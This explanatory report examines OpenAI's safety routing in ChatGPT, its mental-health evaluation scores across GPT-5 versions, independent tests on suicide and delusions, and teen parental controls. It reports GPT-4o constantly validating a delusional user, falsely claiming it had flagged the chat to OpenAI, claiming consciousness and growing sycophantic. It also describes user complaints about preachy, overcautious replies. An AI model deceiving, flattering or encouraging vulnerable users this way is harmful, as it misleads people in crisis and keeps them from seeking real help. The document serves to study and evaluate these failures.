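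Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on X, writing that OpenAI had "started testing a new safety routing system" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) dates his post to the same day. Turley said that ChatGPT switched models message by message and only temporarily, and would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Turley also described a broader trigger. OpenAI's example on 2 September was acute distress, but he referred to "sensitive and emotional topics", which would include non-emergencies such as a conversation about a divorce or a dead pet. The Decoder pointed out the difference in wording.

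Many subscribers were furious that they could not turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened, Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. One complained that the menu for choosing a model was now "basically UI theater". TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* that many experts and users had welcomed the safety features, while critics thought OpenAI was being too cautious.

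GPT-4o's defenders kept complaining about routing for months, though it was not their main grievance. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from X, dated August 2025 to March 2026, and used a language model to sort them by subject. Of those with enough text to classify, 7.9 per cent were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and similar interventions. Nearly twice as many were mainly about how OpenAI had handled the controversy and whether users could trust it, though some of that distrust may also have come from the switching.

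### Missed crises and false alarms

A classifier can miss a message from someone in danger, who then gets a reply from the model OpenAI trusts less. It can also flag a message from someone who is fine. These false alarms usually do less harm, since the user gets a slower or more guarded reply, but they affect many more people.

The reason is that only a tiny share of messages involve a crisis. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 in every million. The table shows what would happen if a classifier caught 90 per cent of those messages and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others. Both rates are invented for illustration.

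| Messages, out of 1 million | Switched | Not switched |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with signs of suicidal thoughts | 450 | 50 |
| 999,500 without | 9,995 | 989,505 |

This classifier switches about 22 messages needlessly for every one it switches correctly, even though it sounds accurate. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of messages, the ratio would fall to about two to one, but a stricter classifier usually misses more real cases. OpenAI compared detecting dangerous conversations to testing for a rare disease, and wrote that "we have to tolerate some false positives".

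Public complaints overrepresent false alarms, because users notice them and post about them. Someone whose crisis the classifier misses gets an ordinary GPT-4o reply and can't tell that anything failed.

Lex checked 48 exchanges for false alarms, with another AI model's help, and found that affectionate messages with no hint of distress went to the safety model. In one comparison, a plain request to shorten the previous reply stayed with the chosen model, while a similar request that began with praise and used the chatbot's nickname, Nexus, went to the safety model. This is one user's data, and the two requests came at different points in a conversation, so earlier messages may have affected the result. Lex was also testing GPT-5's automatic mode rather than GPT-4o.

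Whether those switches were mistakes depends on what OpenAI was trying to detect. The company was beginning to treat emotional reliance as a risk in itself. If it meant to switch affectionate messages for that reason, the classifier worked as intended, and the company was wrong to describe the trigger as acute distress.

Other reported switches are harder to defend. In November 2025, OpenAI staff invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit and received more than 1,200 comments, most of them critical, according to The Decoder. Users said that venting about work or describing a fight in Dungeons & Dragons had triggered a switch. The Decoder cautioned that people on that forum follow ChatGPT far more closely than most users do.

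### Disclosure and consent

Lex overstated the case by calling the router "undisclosed". OpenAI had announced it 25 days earlier and said it would override the user's choice of model. But the announcement described a narrower trigger and gave no start date, so a subscriber who read it could still not have known why GPT-4o suddenly sounded different. Lex also argued that OpenAI might be breaching Australian consumer law by supplying a different product from the one users had selected. The September announcement weakens that argument but doesn't defeat it, because many of the switches Lex recorded went beyond what OpenAI had described.

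Telling users about a switch only when they ask is poor disclosure, because they have to suspect it first. ChatGPT already had a better method. The Decoder reported that since August 2025, users had been able to see which model wrote a reply by hovering over the regenerate button. By November, some switched replies carried a visible label, "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". Putting a label like this on every switched reply would have resolved most of the complaints about secrecy without weakening the safeguard. The label only has to name the model, so it need not reveal to a distressed person that software has flagged her as being in crisis.

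The demand for an opt-out is more difficult. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* on OpenAI's forum, one subscriber wanted to lock a chat to GPT-4o, the model they were paying for. Nield compared the system to watching television with parental controls on in a house with no children.

Altman gave a partial reply in October, while defending plans to give adults more freedom. He said OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis "very differently from users who are not", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* (2025). Six of the eight users in the first eight lawsuits were adults, which supports his point. An opt-out would also appeal most to people who were deeply attached to GPT-4o, including some the safeguard was meant to protect.

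This is a good reason to refuse an opt-out for messages about suicide, but not for an adult's complaints about her boss. OpenAI could have kept the switch compulsory when a message showed signs of immediate danger and let adults turn it off for other emotional subjects. The classifier would still have misjudged some borderline messages, but subscribers would have had much less to object to.

### A colder reply at a bad moment

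Some users objected to how the switch affects people in distress, who confide in a warm, familiar chatbot and get the next reply in a different voice. People in the Reddit discussion described the newer models as cold, or like a therapist trying too hard to keep a distance. Neurodivergent users said they relied on ChatGPT to behave predictably. OpenAI's rule against quitting conversations about self-harm is meant to keep users from feeling dismissed, but an abrupt change of tone could also make them feel that way.

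Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested whether newer models are less empathetic than GPT-4o. They ran 14 scripted conversations five times each with GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5. An automated tool scored the 2,100 replies out of 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini averaged 8.83, a difference too small to be meaningful. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis, but it was more likely to give advice that should come from a professional, especially in a scenario about panic attacks.

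These results count against the claim that the newer models are less empathetic, at least in what they write. They don't settle the complaint about routing, because each test conversation used only one model and so couldn't show the effect of switching partway through. Automated scoring may also miss wording that a frightened person would find cold.

OpenAI accepted part of the criticism when it announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, promising to address "overly cautious or preachy responses" in ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2026).

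### Does switching help?

The evidence that routing itself helps is indirect. OpenAI reported large improvements in October 2025, but mostly by comparing models. For instance, in its addendum to the GPT-5 safety report, OpenAI compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant, the fast model. It did not compare GPT-4o chats with and without routing.

OpenAI attributed the 65 per cent fall in unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model", so routing may have contributed. But OpenAI did not separate the two, and the whole improvement could have come from the model.

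The main argument for routing is therefore that clinicians found fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations. A person whose message the classifier flagged probably got a safer answer. The overall benefit also depends on how many crises the classifier missed and on what GPT-4o wrote after the chat switched back to it. Some users may have learned to hide their feelings to avoid a switch, which would make a real crisis harder to detect.

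OpenAI could have measured the effect of the switching by introducing it to some GPT-4o users before others and comparing the two groups' conversations. It could also have published the classifier's error rates. Without such figures, safety routing looks like a sensible precaution, but the size of its effect is unknown.

### What became of the routing

On 3 October 2025, six days after Turley's post, OpenAI began sending sensitive messages from GPT-5's automatic mode, or from a model without reasoning such as GPT-4o, to GPT-5 Instant. The company wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that an updated GPT-5 Instant now handled distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, and that the change would get users help faster. OpenAI had first justified switching models by the advantages of reasoning, but a month later it was relying on better training instead. The "thinking mini" labels that users saw in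 November suggest that ChatGPT still sent some messages to a small reasoning model.

On 11 December, OpenAI stopped automatic switching to reasoning for people on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described the change as a way "to maximize choice". Gizmodo called it a cost-saving measure and reported that OpenAI had stopped sending sensitive queries to its reasoning model, partly because it thought the new GPT-5.2 Instant handled them better. Users probably lost less than this suggests, because OpenAI had already made a fast model the main destination for such queries in October, and free users could not choose GPT-4o.

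ChatGPT originally switched models to move sensitive chats off GPT-4o, and that purpose ended when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI has since focused on making the default model more careful, partly through its safety summaries. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), ChatGPT uses these summaries only when they bear on a serious risk, and people in the company's tests had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them. The summaries should therefore annoy users less than a change of model.

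OpenAI also kept the ordinary router after retiring GPT-4o. In mid-2026, users could turn off automatic switching between the fast and thinking versions of GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*.

It is less clear whether ChatGPT still changes models when a user is in distress. OpenAI's mental health posts of February and May 2026 describe other safeguards but do not mention switching. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* told users that selecting GPT-5.6 Sol "keeps your conversation on GPT-5.6", and stated no exception for sensitive messages. If OpenAI still switches models for those messages, it should say so there, where people choose their model.

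## How much better do the changed models respond?

OpenAI measured large improvements after it updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025. Independent studies support its claim that newer models respond better to delusional users than GPT-4o did, though researchers found that GPT-5 also went along with delusions. The evidence on suicide is more mixed. A campaign group counted more harmful replies from the original GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, and in OpenAI's tests two models from 2026 did worse on self-harm than their predecessor from December 2025.

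### How many people show signs of a crisis

In its post of 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. A share of 0.15 per cent is 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
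| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The estimates also cover a single week. The number of different people over a year would be higher, because different people have crises in different weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users. At the October rates, about 630,000 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million signs of suicidal planning.

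OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved. As with safety routing, false alarms may outnumber real cases, so the true numbers could be far lower. They could also be higher, since someone may plan a suicide without saying anything the system detects.

The figures do not show how many people ChatGPT made ill. About one American adult in 20 reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a service with 800 million users would receive messages from many suicidal people however it behaved. According to Columbia Magazine, researchers at Columbia University said they had no reason to think chatbot use alone could cause psychosis, and suspected that the reported breakdowns involved people already close to serious mental illness. Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, who report no psychiatric history, would dispute that in their own cases.

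*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched health records from a US medical system for patients whose psychosis had worsened through contact with a chatbot. It put the prevalence at 0.013 per cent and described this as converging with OpenAI's estimates. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the researchers counted patients with a recorded diagnosis of psychosis, while OpenAI counted users and messages in a week, without any diagnosis. More usefully, the study found that these cases were most common among people having their first psychotic episode, who may not yet have a doctor or know what is happening to them.

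### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested the October update in three ways. It estimated how often ChatGPT gave substandard replies in real use, asked clinicians to compare replies from different models, and had a language model grade replies to difficult test conversations.

| Subject | Fall in substandard replies in real use | Fall in undesired replies against GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 |
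|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% | 97% |

A 65 per cent fall in substandard replies in real use means about 35 remained for every 100 before the update. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so outsiders cannot work out how many people still received them.

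Only the clinicians compared the new model directly with GPT-4o, so their result is the most relevant to the lawsuits. They judged 1,814 replies across the three subjects. For every 100 undesired replies GPT-4o gave, the new model gave between 48 and 61, depending on the subject. Platformer, a technology newsletter, took this as a sign that OpenAI still needed to improve further. That is a fair reading, although the clinicians were judging hard cases, and either model would give fewer bad replies in ordinary conversations.

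The automated scores compare two versions of GPT-5, each tested on more than 1,000 conversations per subject. The August version met OpenAI's standard in 27 per cent of the mental health tests. OpenAI created the tests for mental health and emotional reliance after releasing the August version and then ran them on it, according to the addendum OpenAI published with the post. It had therefore released GPT-5 to hundreds of millions of people without these two tests, three months after withdrawing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

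OpenAI also tested long conversations in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. It had admitted a weakness in such conversations on the day the Raines sued. It reported that its latest models remained more than 95 per cent reliable, but did not say whether this counted single replies or whole conversations. The difference matters because if one reply in 20 failed, a conversation with 200 replies would contain about ten failures.

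### Why the gains may look larger than they are

OpenAI built the automated tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it lowers the "before" score. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so even an unchanged model would pass some of the tests it had failed the first time. This effect may explain part of the rise from 27 to 92 per cent, but probably not most of it.

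The tests are also harsher than normal use. *OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a safety report on the next pair of models, explains that many of the tests are very long conversations in which an older model has already behaved badly, and the new model has to change course. This is artificial for a new user but realistic for someone who had been talking to GPT-4o for months before GPT-5 took over the chat.

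A bigger problem is that OpenAI graded the model against the same guides it had written to train it, so a high score may not mean that the model responds better to users. The clinicians were a partial check on this, because they could use their own judgement. They recorded a 39 per cent fall in failures on mental health, while the automated grader recorded an 89 per cent fall, from 73 per cent of tests to 8 per cent. The two results are not directly comparable, because the clinicians used a different baseline, GPT-4o, but the gap is a reason to give the clinicians' figure more weight.

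The clinicians' verdicts are uncertain too. They agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which is only moderate, since two people deciding by coin toss would agree half the time. OpenAI also did not say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply.

Two weeks after publishing the October scores, OpenAI released new scores for the same two versions of GPT-5 in its November report on GPT-5.1. The mental health score again rose, from 25 to 94 per cent. In the October addendum, the score for conversations in which a user expresses an intent to self-harm had risen from 87.4 to 93.3 per cent, but in the November report both versions scored 89.3 per cent. The score for refusing to give self-harm instructions still rose, from 85.8 to 94.3 per cent.

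GPT-5 Thinking was OpenAI's original example of a safer model to route distressed users to. In the November scores, it passed only 46.6 per cent of the mental health tests. It still did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant, which passed 25.1 per cent, and it was the strongest of the three models on self-harm.

| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant, October |
|---|---|---|---|
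| Mental health | 25.1% | 46.6% | 94.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 81.2% | 98.6% |
| Intent to self-harm | 89.3% | 95.9% | 89.3% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 85.8% | 97.9% | 94.3% |

For delusions and emotional reliance, the scores support OpenAI's decision in October to use the updated Instant model for sensitive messages instead. But they suggest the switch may have given suicidal users slightly worse replies in exchange for faster ones.

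Even a perfect score would not show that fewer people died. OpenAI's standard covers everything from an overly agreeable tone to dangerous information, and reducing the first helps a suicidal person much less than reducing the second. People can also ignore a good reply, as Adam Raine apparently ignored many referrals. To know whether the update saved lives, researchers would need data on what happened to people after their conversations, and OpenAI published none.

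Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI before analysing the Brooks conversations. According to Santa Clara University, he argued that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that make them look in control of mental health risks. OpenAI did publish some unflattering numbers, including the 27 per cent, but it chose which measurements to release and when. Independent tests therefore deserve more weight here than their small size would suggest.

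### Outside tests on suicide and self-harm

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online harms, published the least favourable comparison on 14 October 2025. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the group sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts each about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. It judged 63 of GPT-5's replies (53 per cent) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43 per cent) harmful, according to Landymore in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*. The 99 per cent in Quinn's headline is the share of GPT-5's replies, harmful or not, that encouraged the user to continue.

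A gap of 11 replies is too small to show which model was safer. If both were equally likely to give a harmful reply, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time, according to a simple test that treats the two sets of replies as independent. The result is better evidence against a large improvement than for a decline. More than half of the replies from GPT-5, which OpenAI had presented as safer, were harmful by the group's standard.

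OpenAI replied that the group had tested the model before the October update and through the API, which lets developers use a model in their own software, instead of through ChatGPT. Because of the timing, the test can only describe the August generation of GPT-5, not the updated model. The use of the API also matters somewhat, because the ChatGPT app can add filters and instructions that the API lacks, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) explains in a guide to auditing chatbots. But OpenAI also runs many of its published safety tests without those safeguards, so if this objection weakens the group's findings, it also limits what can be concluded about the app from OpenAI's scores.

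The group blamed "safe completion", a training method that teaches GPT-5 to give whatever part of an answer it classes as safe, where earlier models would have refused. It argued that refusals had prevented harm more effectively, according to *MLex's OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). The Raines' argument is similar. The group and OpenAI's clinicians may have disagreed because the group tested whether the model would provide dangerous information, while the clinicians judged how it treated someone in distress. GPT-5 could respond better to people in distress and still be more likely than earlier models to give part of an answer to a dangerous request.

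*Beyond Simulations* measured how often each of three generations of GPT-5 directly answered 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk.

| Questions | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 54.4% | 67.7% | 60.2% |
| High risk (5 questions) | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Very high risk (6 questions) | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |

The first row is a poor guide to safety because a direct answer is often appropriate, such as when someone asks for a national statistic. Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support, answered only 11 per cent of the questions directly, but a product can also reach a low figure by declining harmless questions. The other rows are more informative. All three models almost never answered the most dangerous questions directly, though GPT-5.1 answered one of them 81 per cent of the time. On high-risk questions, GPT-5.1 was more than twice as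 likely as GPT-5 to answer directly, but that group had only five questions, so one or two could account for much of the difference. Still, the result suggests that OpenAI may have missed a decline when its early measurements of real use showed no clear change on self-harm between the October model and GPT-5.1 Instant.

Two studies found that OpenAI's newer models did better than its older ones. *Between Help and Harm* compared how five models handled messages typical of mental health crises, and found gpt-5-nano significantly safer than gpt-4o-mini. These are smaller relatives of the models in ChatGPT, so the result is better evidence about OpenAI's training methods than about what an ordinary user would have seen. In Keeman and Keeman's scripted conversations, GPT-5-mini recognised crises better than GPT-4o, but this result has the same limit.

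### Outside tests on delusions

Adler's analysis of Brooks's full transcript, which runs to about a million words, is the most detailed public account of how GPT-4o behaved as a delusion developed. Fortune (2025) reported that Adler found ChatGPT constantly validated Brooks and repeatedly told him, falsely, that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that even Adler began to doubt his own expertise as he read the logs.

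The false reports matter because a user who believes staff are watching has less reason to look for help elsewhere. Karen Enneking makes a similar allegation about her son. The October addendum covers dangerous content, emotional reliance and delusions, and checks the model's accuracy on short factual questions, but it does not score what ChatGPT tells a distressed person about its own safety features.

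A single transcript cannot show how common such conversations are or whether GPT-5 would have done better. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied 19 people whose use of chatbots had gone badly wrong. Their logs contain about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. Nine logs involved supposed scientific breakthroughs, including faster-than-light travel, which was also the subject of Irwin's delusion. Nine involved the belief that the AI was sentient. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so much of the total must come from a small number of very long conversations, which short tests would miss.

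GPT-4o accounted for 81 per cent of the chats and GPT-5 for 11.8 per cent. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for over a year, so its larger share does not prove it was more dangerous. The researchers had too little data to compare the two models, but they found that GPT-5 was still sycophantic and went along with delusions.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 more directly, testing both in the ChatGPT app and through the API. It therefore avoids the objection OpenAI raised against the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Its raters said GPT-4o claimed to be conscious, told the user to "stay with me" and grew more sycophantic as the conversation went on. One rater wrote that GPT-5, through the API, "de-escalated the user's more delusional impulses". Another complained that it "keeps entertaining the ideas" when it could have ended the conversation. A rater who read GPT-5's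 responses in the app first thought it was reinforcing the delusion, but on a closer reading found that it was repeating itself in elaborate language.

These comments favour GPT-5, though less clearly than OpenAI's scores do. They also show how hard these conversations are to judge. One rater called GPT-4o's sycophancy "very well done" and concluded that the conversation did not seem dangerous. A delusion often looks harmless to an outsider until the person acts on it, as Brooks did when he started writing to security agencies.

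The health records study cites simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in extended conversations and GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusional premise. *You're Not Crazy*, a case report, describes a woman who had been in hospital with psychosis linked to her use of ChatGPT. She went back to it after her discharge and found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", but she relapsed about three months later, after losing sleep during air travel. Her doctors had also stopped her antipsychotic drug and restarted a stimulant, so the relapse is weak evidence about the chatbot either way. It does illustrate why a safer model may not be enough for someone whose illness has several causes.

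Newer tests address some of these gaps. *DelusionEval* (2026) takes real conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, gives another model the same history and compares its reply with the one the person originally received. This avoids the main weakness of simulated users, who may not write like people in a delusion, but it cannot show how the person would have responded to a better reply. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) simulates 16-turn conversations with 30 invented users, once with a delusional story and once without, to test whether the delusion itself distracts a chatbot from the user's distress.

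### The newer models

OpenAI kept publishing scores as it replaced GPT-5. GPT-5.1 Instant, from November 2025, scored lower than its predecessor on emotional reliance and on mental health, where the score fell from 94.4 to 88.3 per cent. OpenAI disclosed both declines but released the model anyway, noting that early measurements of real use showed a slight improvement on mental health, with low statistical confidence. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant scored 99.5 per cent on mental health. The reasoning version rose from 68.4 to 91.5 per cent, largely closing the gap that had made GPT-5 Thinking a doubtful choice for people with delusions.

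Scores were so high that the tests could no longer separate one good model from another. OpenAI introduced harder tests in *OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), in which a program plays a user in distress and reacts to what the model writes. OpenAI grades every reply, whereas the older tests graded only the last. This is much closer to the situation in the lawsuits, in which harmful replies built up over time. The scores below, from *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), show the share of replies that followed OpenAI's policies.

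| Simulated conversations | GPT-5.1 Instant (November 2025) | GPT-5.2 Instant (December 2025) | GPT-5.3 Instant (March 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 81.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 97.6% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| Self-harm | 84.2% | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.3% |

Replies about delusions have improved greatly since GPT-5.1, and the improvement has lasted. On self-harm, however, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 2.4 per cent with GPT-5.2 to 8.7 per cent with GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledged the decline when it released GPT-5.3, but said it had seen no increase in bad replies about self-harm during trials with real users. That is somewhat reassuring, but such replies are so rare in normal use that a short trial could easily miss an increase. OpenAI had also designed GPT-5.3 to use fewer unnecessary caveats, after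 months of complaints that ChatGPT was preachy. It did not link this change to the decline, but training a model to hedge less may also make it give fewer warnings.

OpenAI's figures are only safe to compare within one report. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 92.5 per cent on the standard self-harm test in December 2025, 87.4 per cent in March 2026 and 83.6 per cent in May. OpenAI says it retests the latest versions of older models and that results vary. Comparing one model's December score with another's May score could therefore show a false decline or hide a real one.

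The reasoning models did better. OpenAI reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that GPT-5.4 Thinking beat its predecessors in all the simulated mental health conversations. To test ordinary use, OpenAI also took recent conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply. This answers the complaint that OpenAI tests only extreme cases, but like DelusionEval, it cannot show how the conversation would have continued.

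In May 2026, OpenAI announced that further training had improved safe responses by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm where the danger became clear only gradually. When the signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 per cent on GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI gave no starting rates, but if the 50 per cent figure means that the share of safe replies rose by half, that share was at most 67 per cent before, because the new share cannot exceed 100. On that reading, OpenAI's model had been failing at least a third of these tests in the spring of 2026, more than a year after Adam Raine's death. The tests were designed to be difficult, but they resemble his case more than a single alarming message does.

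*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports significant gains in handling conversations where no single message reveals that the user intends self-harm. OpenAI also found the model less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats. If both results hold in everyday use, OpenAI has reduced the trade-off between safety and warmth that made its earlier changes unpopular with GPT-4o's users.

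## What do the new protections for teenagers do?

OpenAI gave parents some control over their teenagers' ChatGPT accounts in September 2025, began estimating users' ages in January 2026 and launched a teen mode that August. In outside tests in 2026, ChatGPT mostly refused dangerous requests from teenage accounts. But alerts to parents often failed to arrive, and the age estimates missed testers who wrote that they were 13.

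### Altman's case for putting safety first

Sam Altman explained the reasons for the measures on 16 September 2025, hours before a congressional hearing on the subject, according to the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025). In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) named three principles and admitted that they conflict. The first is privacy. He argued that conversations with AI deserve the same kind of protection as those between patients and doctors, with exceptions for dangers such as a threat to someone's life. The second is freedom, which means that adults should get flirtatious talk, or help with a story that depicts a suicide, if they want it. The third is that teenagers' safety comes before their privacy and freedom.

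Few people would dispute that ranking, since the law already restricts what minors may buy and do. Applying it is harder, because OpenAI has to identify teenagers before it can treat them differently. Some adults will therefore have to prove their age, which Altman called a privacy compromise worth making.

He also wrote that ChatGPT would not "engage in discussions about suicide" or self-harm with under-18s, even in creative writing. Read literally, that would have reversed OpenAI's instruction that ChatGPT never quit such a conversation, and it would have met much of the Raines' complaint about how ChatGPT treated their son. OpenAI did not go that far. In 2026, testers found that ChatGPT still discussed suicide with 13-year-olds' accounts but generally refused to provide methods, which is probably the better policy.

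### What a parent can set

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025 (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). A parent sends an invitation to link accounts, and nothing changes until the teenager accepts it. A teenager can also invite a parent. A parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time.

Linking the accounts automatically turns on a filter that reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Only the parent can switch it off. Most other settings require the parent to make a choice. The defaults below come from OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* (October 2026).

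| Setting | If the parent changes nothing |
|---|---|
| Filter for sensitive content | On |
| Safety alerts to the parent | On |
| Quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable | None |
| Memory of earlier chats | On, except in some regions |
| Voice conversations | On |
| Creating and editing images | On |
| Use of the teenager's chats to improve OpenAI's models | On |

Memory and constant availability are two of the five features that the plaintiffs object to. Parents can now limit both once they link their account to their teenager's, but by default memory stays on and ChatGPT is available all night.

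OpenAI appears to have turned on training with teenagers' chats by default during 2026. An earlier help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed it as off. A company that ranks teenagers' safety first could easily have left it off, since the filter and alerts do not depend on it.

Parents cannot read their child's conversations, either live or afterward. This gives teenagers some privacy and may make them more willing to link their accounts to a parent's. It also means a parent would not notice conversations shifting slowly from homework to loneliness to suicide, as Adam Raine's did, unless the shift triggered an alert.

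### A willing teenager and an informed parent

Common Sense Media (2025) pointed out that the controls work only if parents know about them, take the time to link accounts and get their teenager's permission. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) highlighted on the day of the launch that a teenager can also unlink at any time. The parent then receives a notice, but the alerts stop and the parent loses control of the settings.

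That notice is a reasonable compromise for a 17-year-old, who could open another account anyway, but a less convincing one for a 13-year-old. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, yet OpenAI does not check for it when they sign up, so a child can use ChatGPT for years without a parent seeing an invitation.

Families have the best chance of receiving an alert later if they link accounts when a child first starts using ChatGPT. A teenager who is already confiding in it about suicide has much more reason to refuse a link than one who uses it only for geometry.

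Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute doubts that many families will use the parental controls. Its *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues from experience with social media that such controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them. When OpenAI launched the teen mode in August 2026, it didn't say how many parent and teen accounts were linked. The potential audience is large. In the institute's 2026 survey, 67 per cent of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots, and 40 per cent named ChatGPT.

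OpenAI warned at the launch that its guardrails were "not foolproof". The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, tested the controls with a simulated teenager's account. *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* describes delays before settings took effect and exposure to risky content. In 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that quiet hours shut down the app, but that a teenager could get around them by changing a setting on the device.

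### How an alert reaches a parent

OpenAI's software looks for messages that suggest a teenager may be thinking of self-harm. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent linked to the teenager's account by email, text message or phone notification.

The alert gives the type of concern and links to sources of support, but does not quote the conversation. According to the security company Bitdefender, the alert tells parents that their child may have mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts and suggests ways to talk about it. With so little detail, parents have to ask their child what is wrong, which is largely the purpose, but they cannot tell how urgent the danger is. In the institute's tests, the alerts also omitted the time of the conversation.

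OpenAI has not made clear when it would contact emergency services. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published alongside Altman's post, OpenAI said it might involve the police in a rare emergency if it could not reach a parent. Altman wrote more firmly that OpenAI "will contact the authorities in case of imminent harm". Two weeks later, OpenAI said it was still working out when and how it should do so. On its October 2026 help page, OpenAI advises parents to call emergency services if their child is in immediate danger, but does not explain when it would call them itself.

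A firm rule on contacting the police would be hard to write, because OpenAI may not know where a teenager is, and a police visit can frighten or endanger someone in a mental health crisis. Families still need to know whether anyone will act if a parent is asleep or has switched off their phone. The Enneking case, which alleges a false promise of a police referral, shows the danger of leaving that unclear.

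OpenAI extended the alerts beyond self-harm in 2026. In July, it updated the parental controls to notify parents if it bans their teenager's account for violent activity. It added alerts about eating disorders on 10 September.

### Alerts that come late

When Common Sense Media tested the alerts in October 2025, they often arrived more than 24 hours after the conversation. A group of experts had written to OpenAI that the most dangerous suicidal crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours, according to *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*. An alert that takes a day may therefore arrive after the crisis has passed or the child has died.

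*ChatGPT for Teens*, the Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 assessment, examined the alerts in more detail. Testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent's account before starting to chat. They posed as four invented teenagers and explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

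Two other accounts, which the testers had used for weeks, each produced two alerts. The first account's alerts came before the teen mode launched, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The second account's alerts came after the launch, one about self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of the testers raising the subject.

The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of worrying chats rather than on how alarming a message is. If so, the system would miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time after a year of using ChatGPT for homework.

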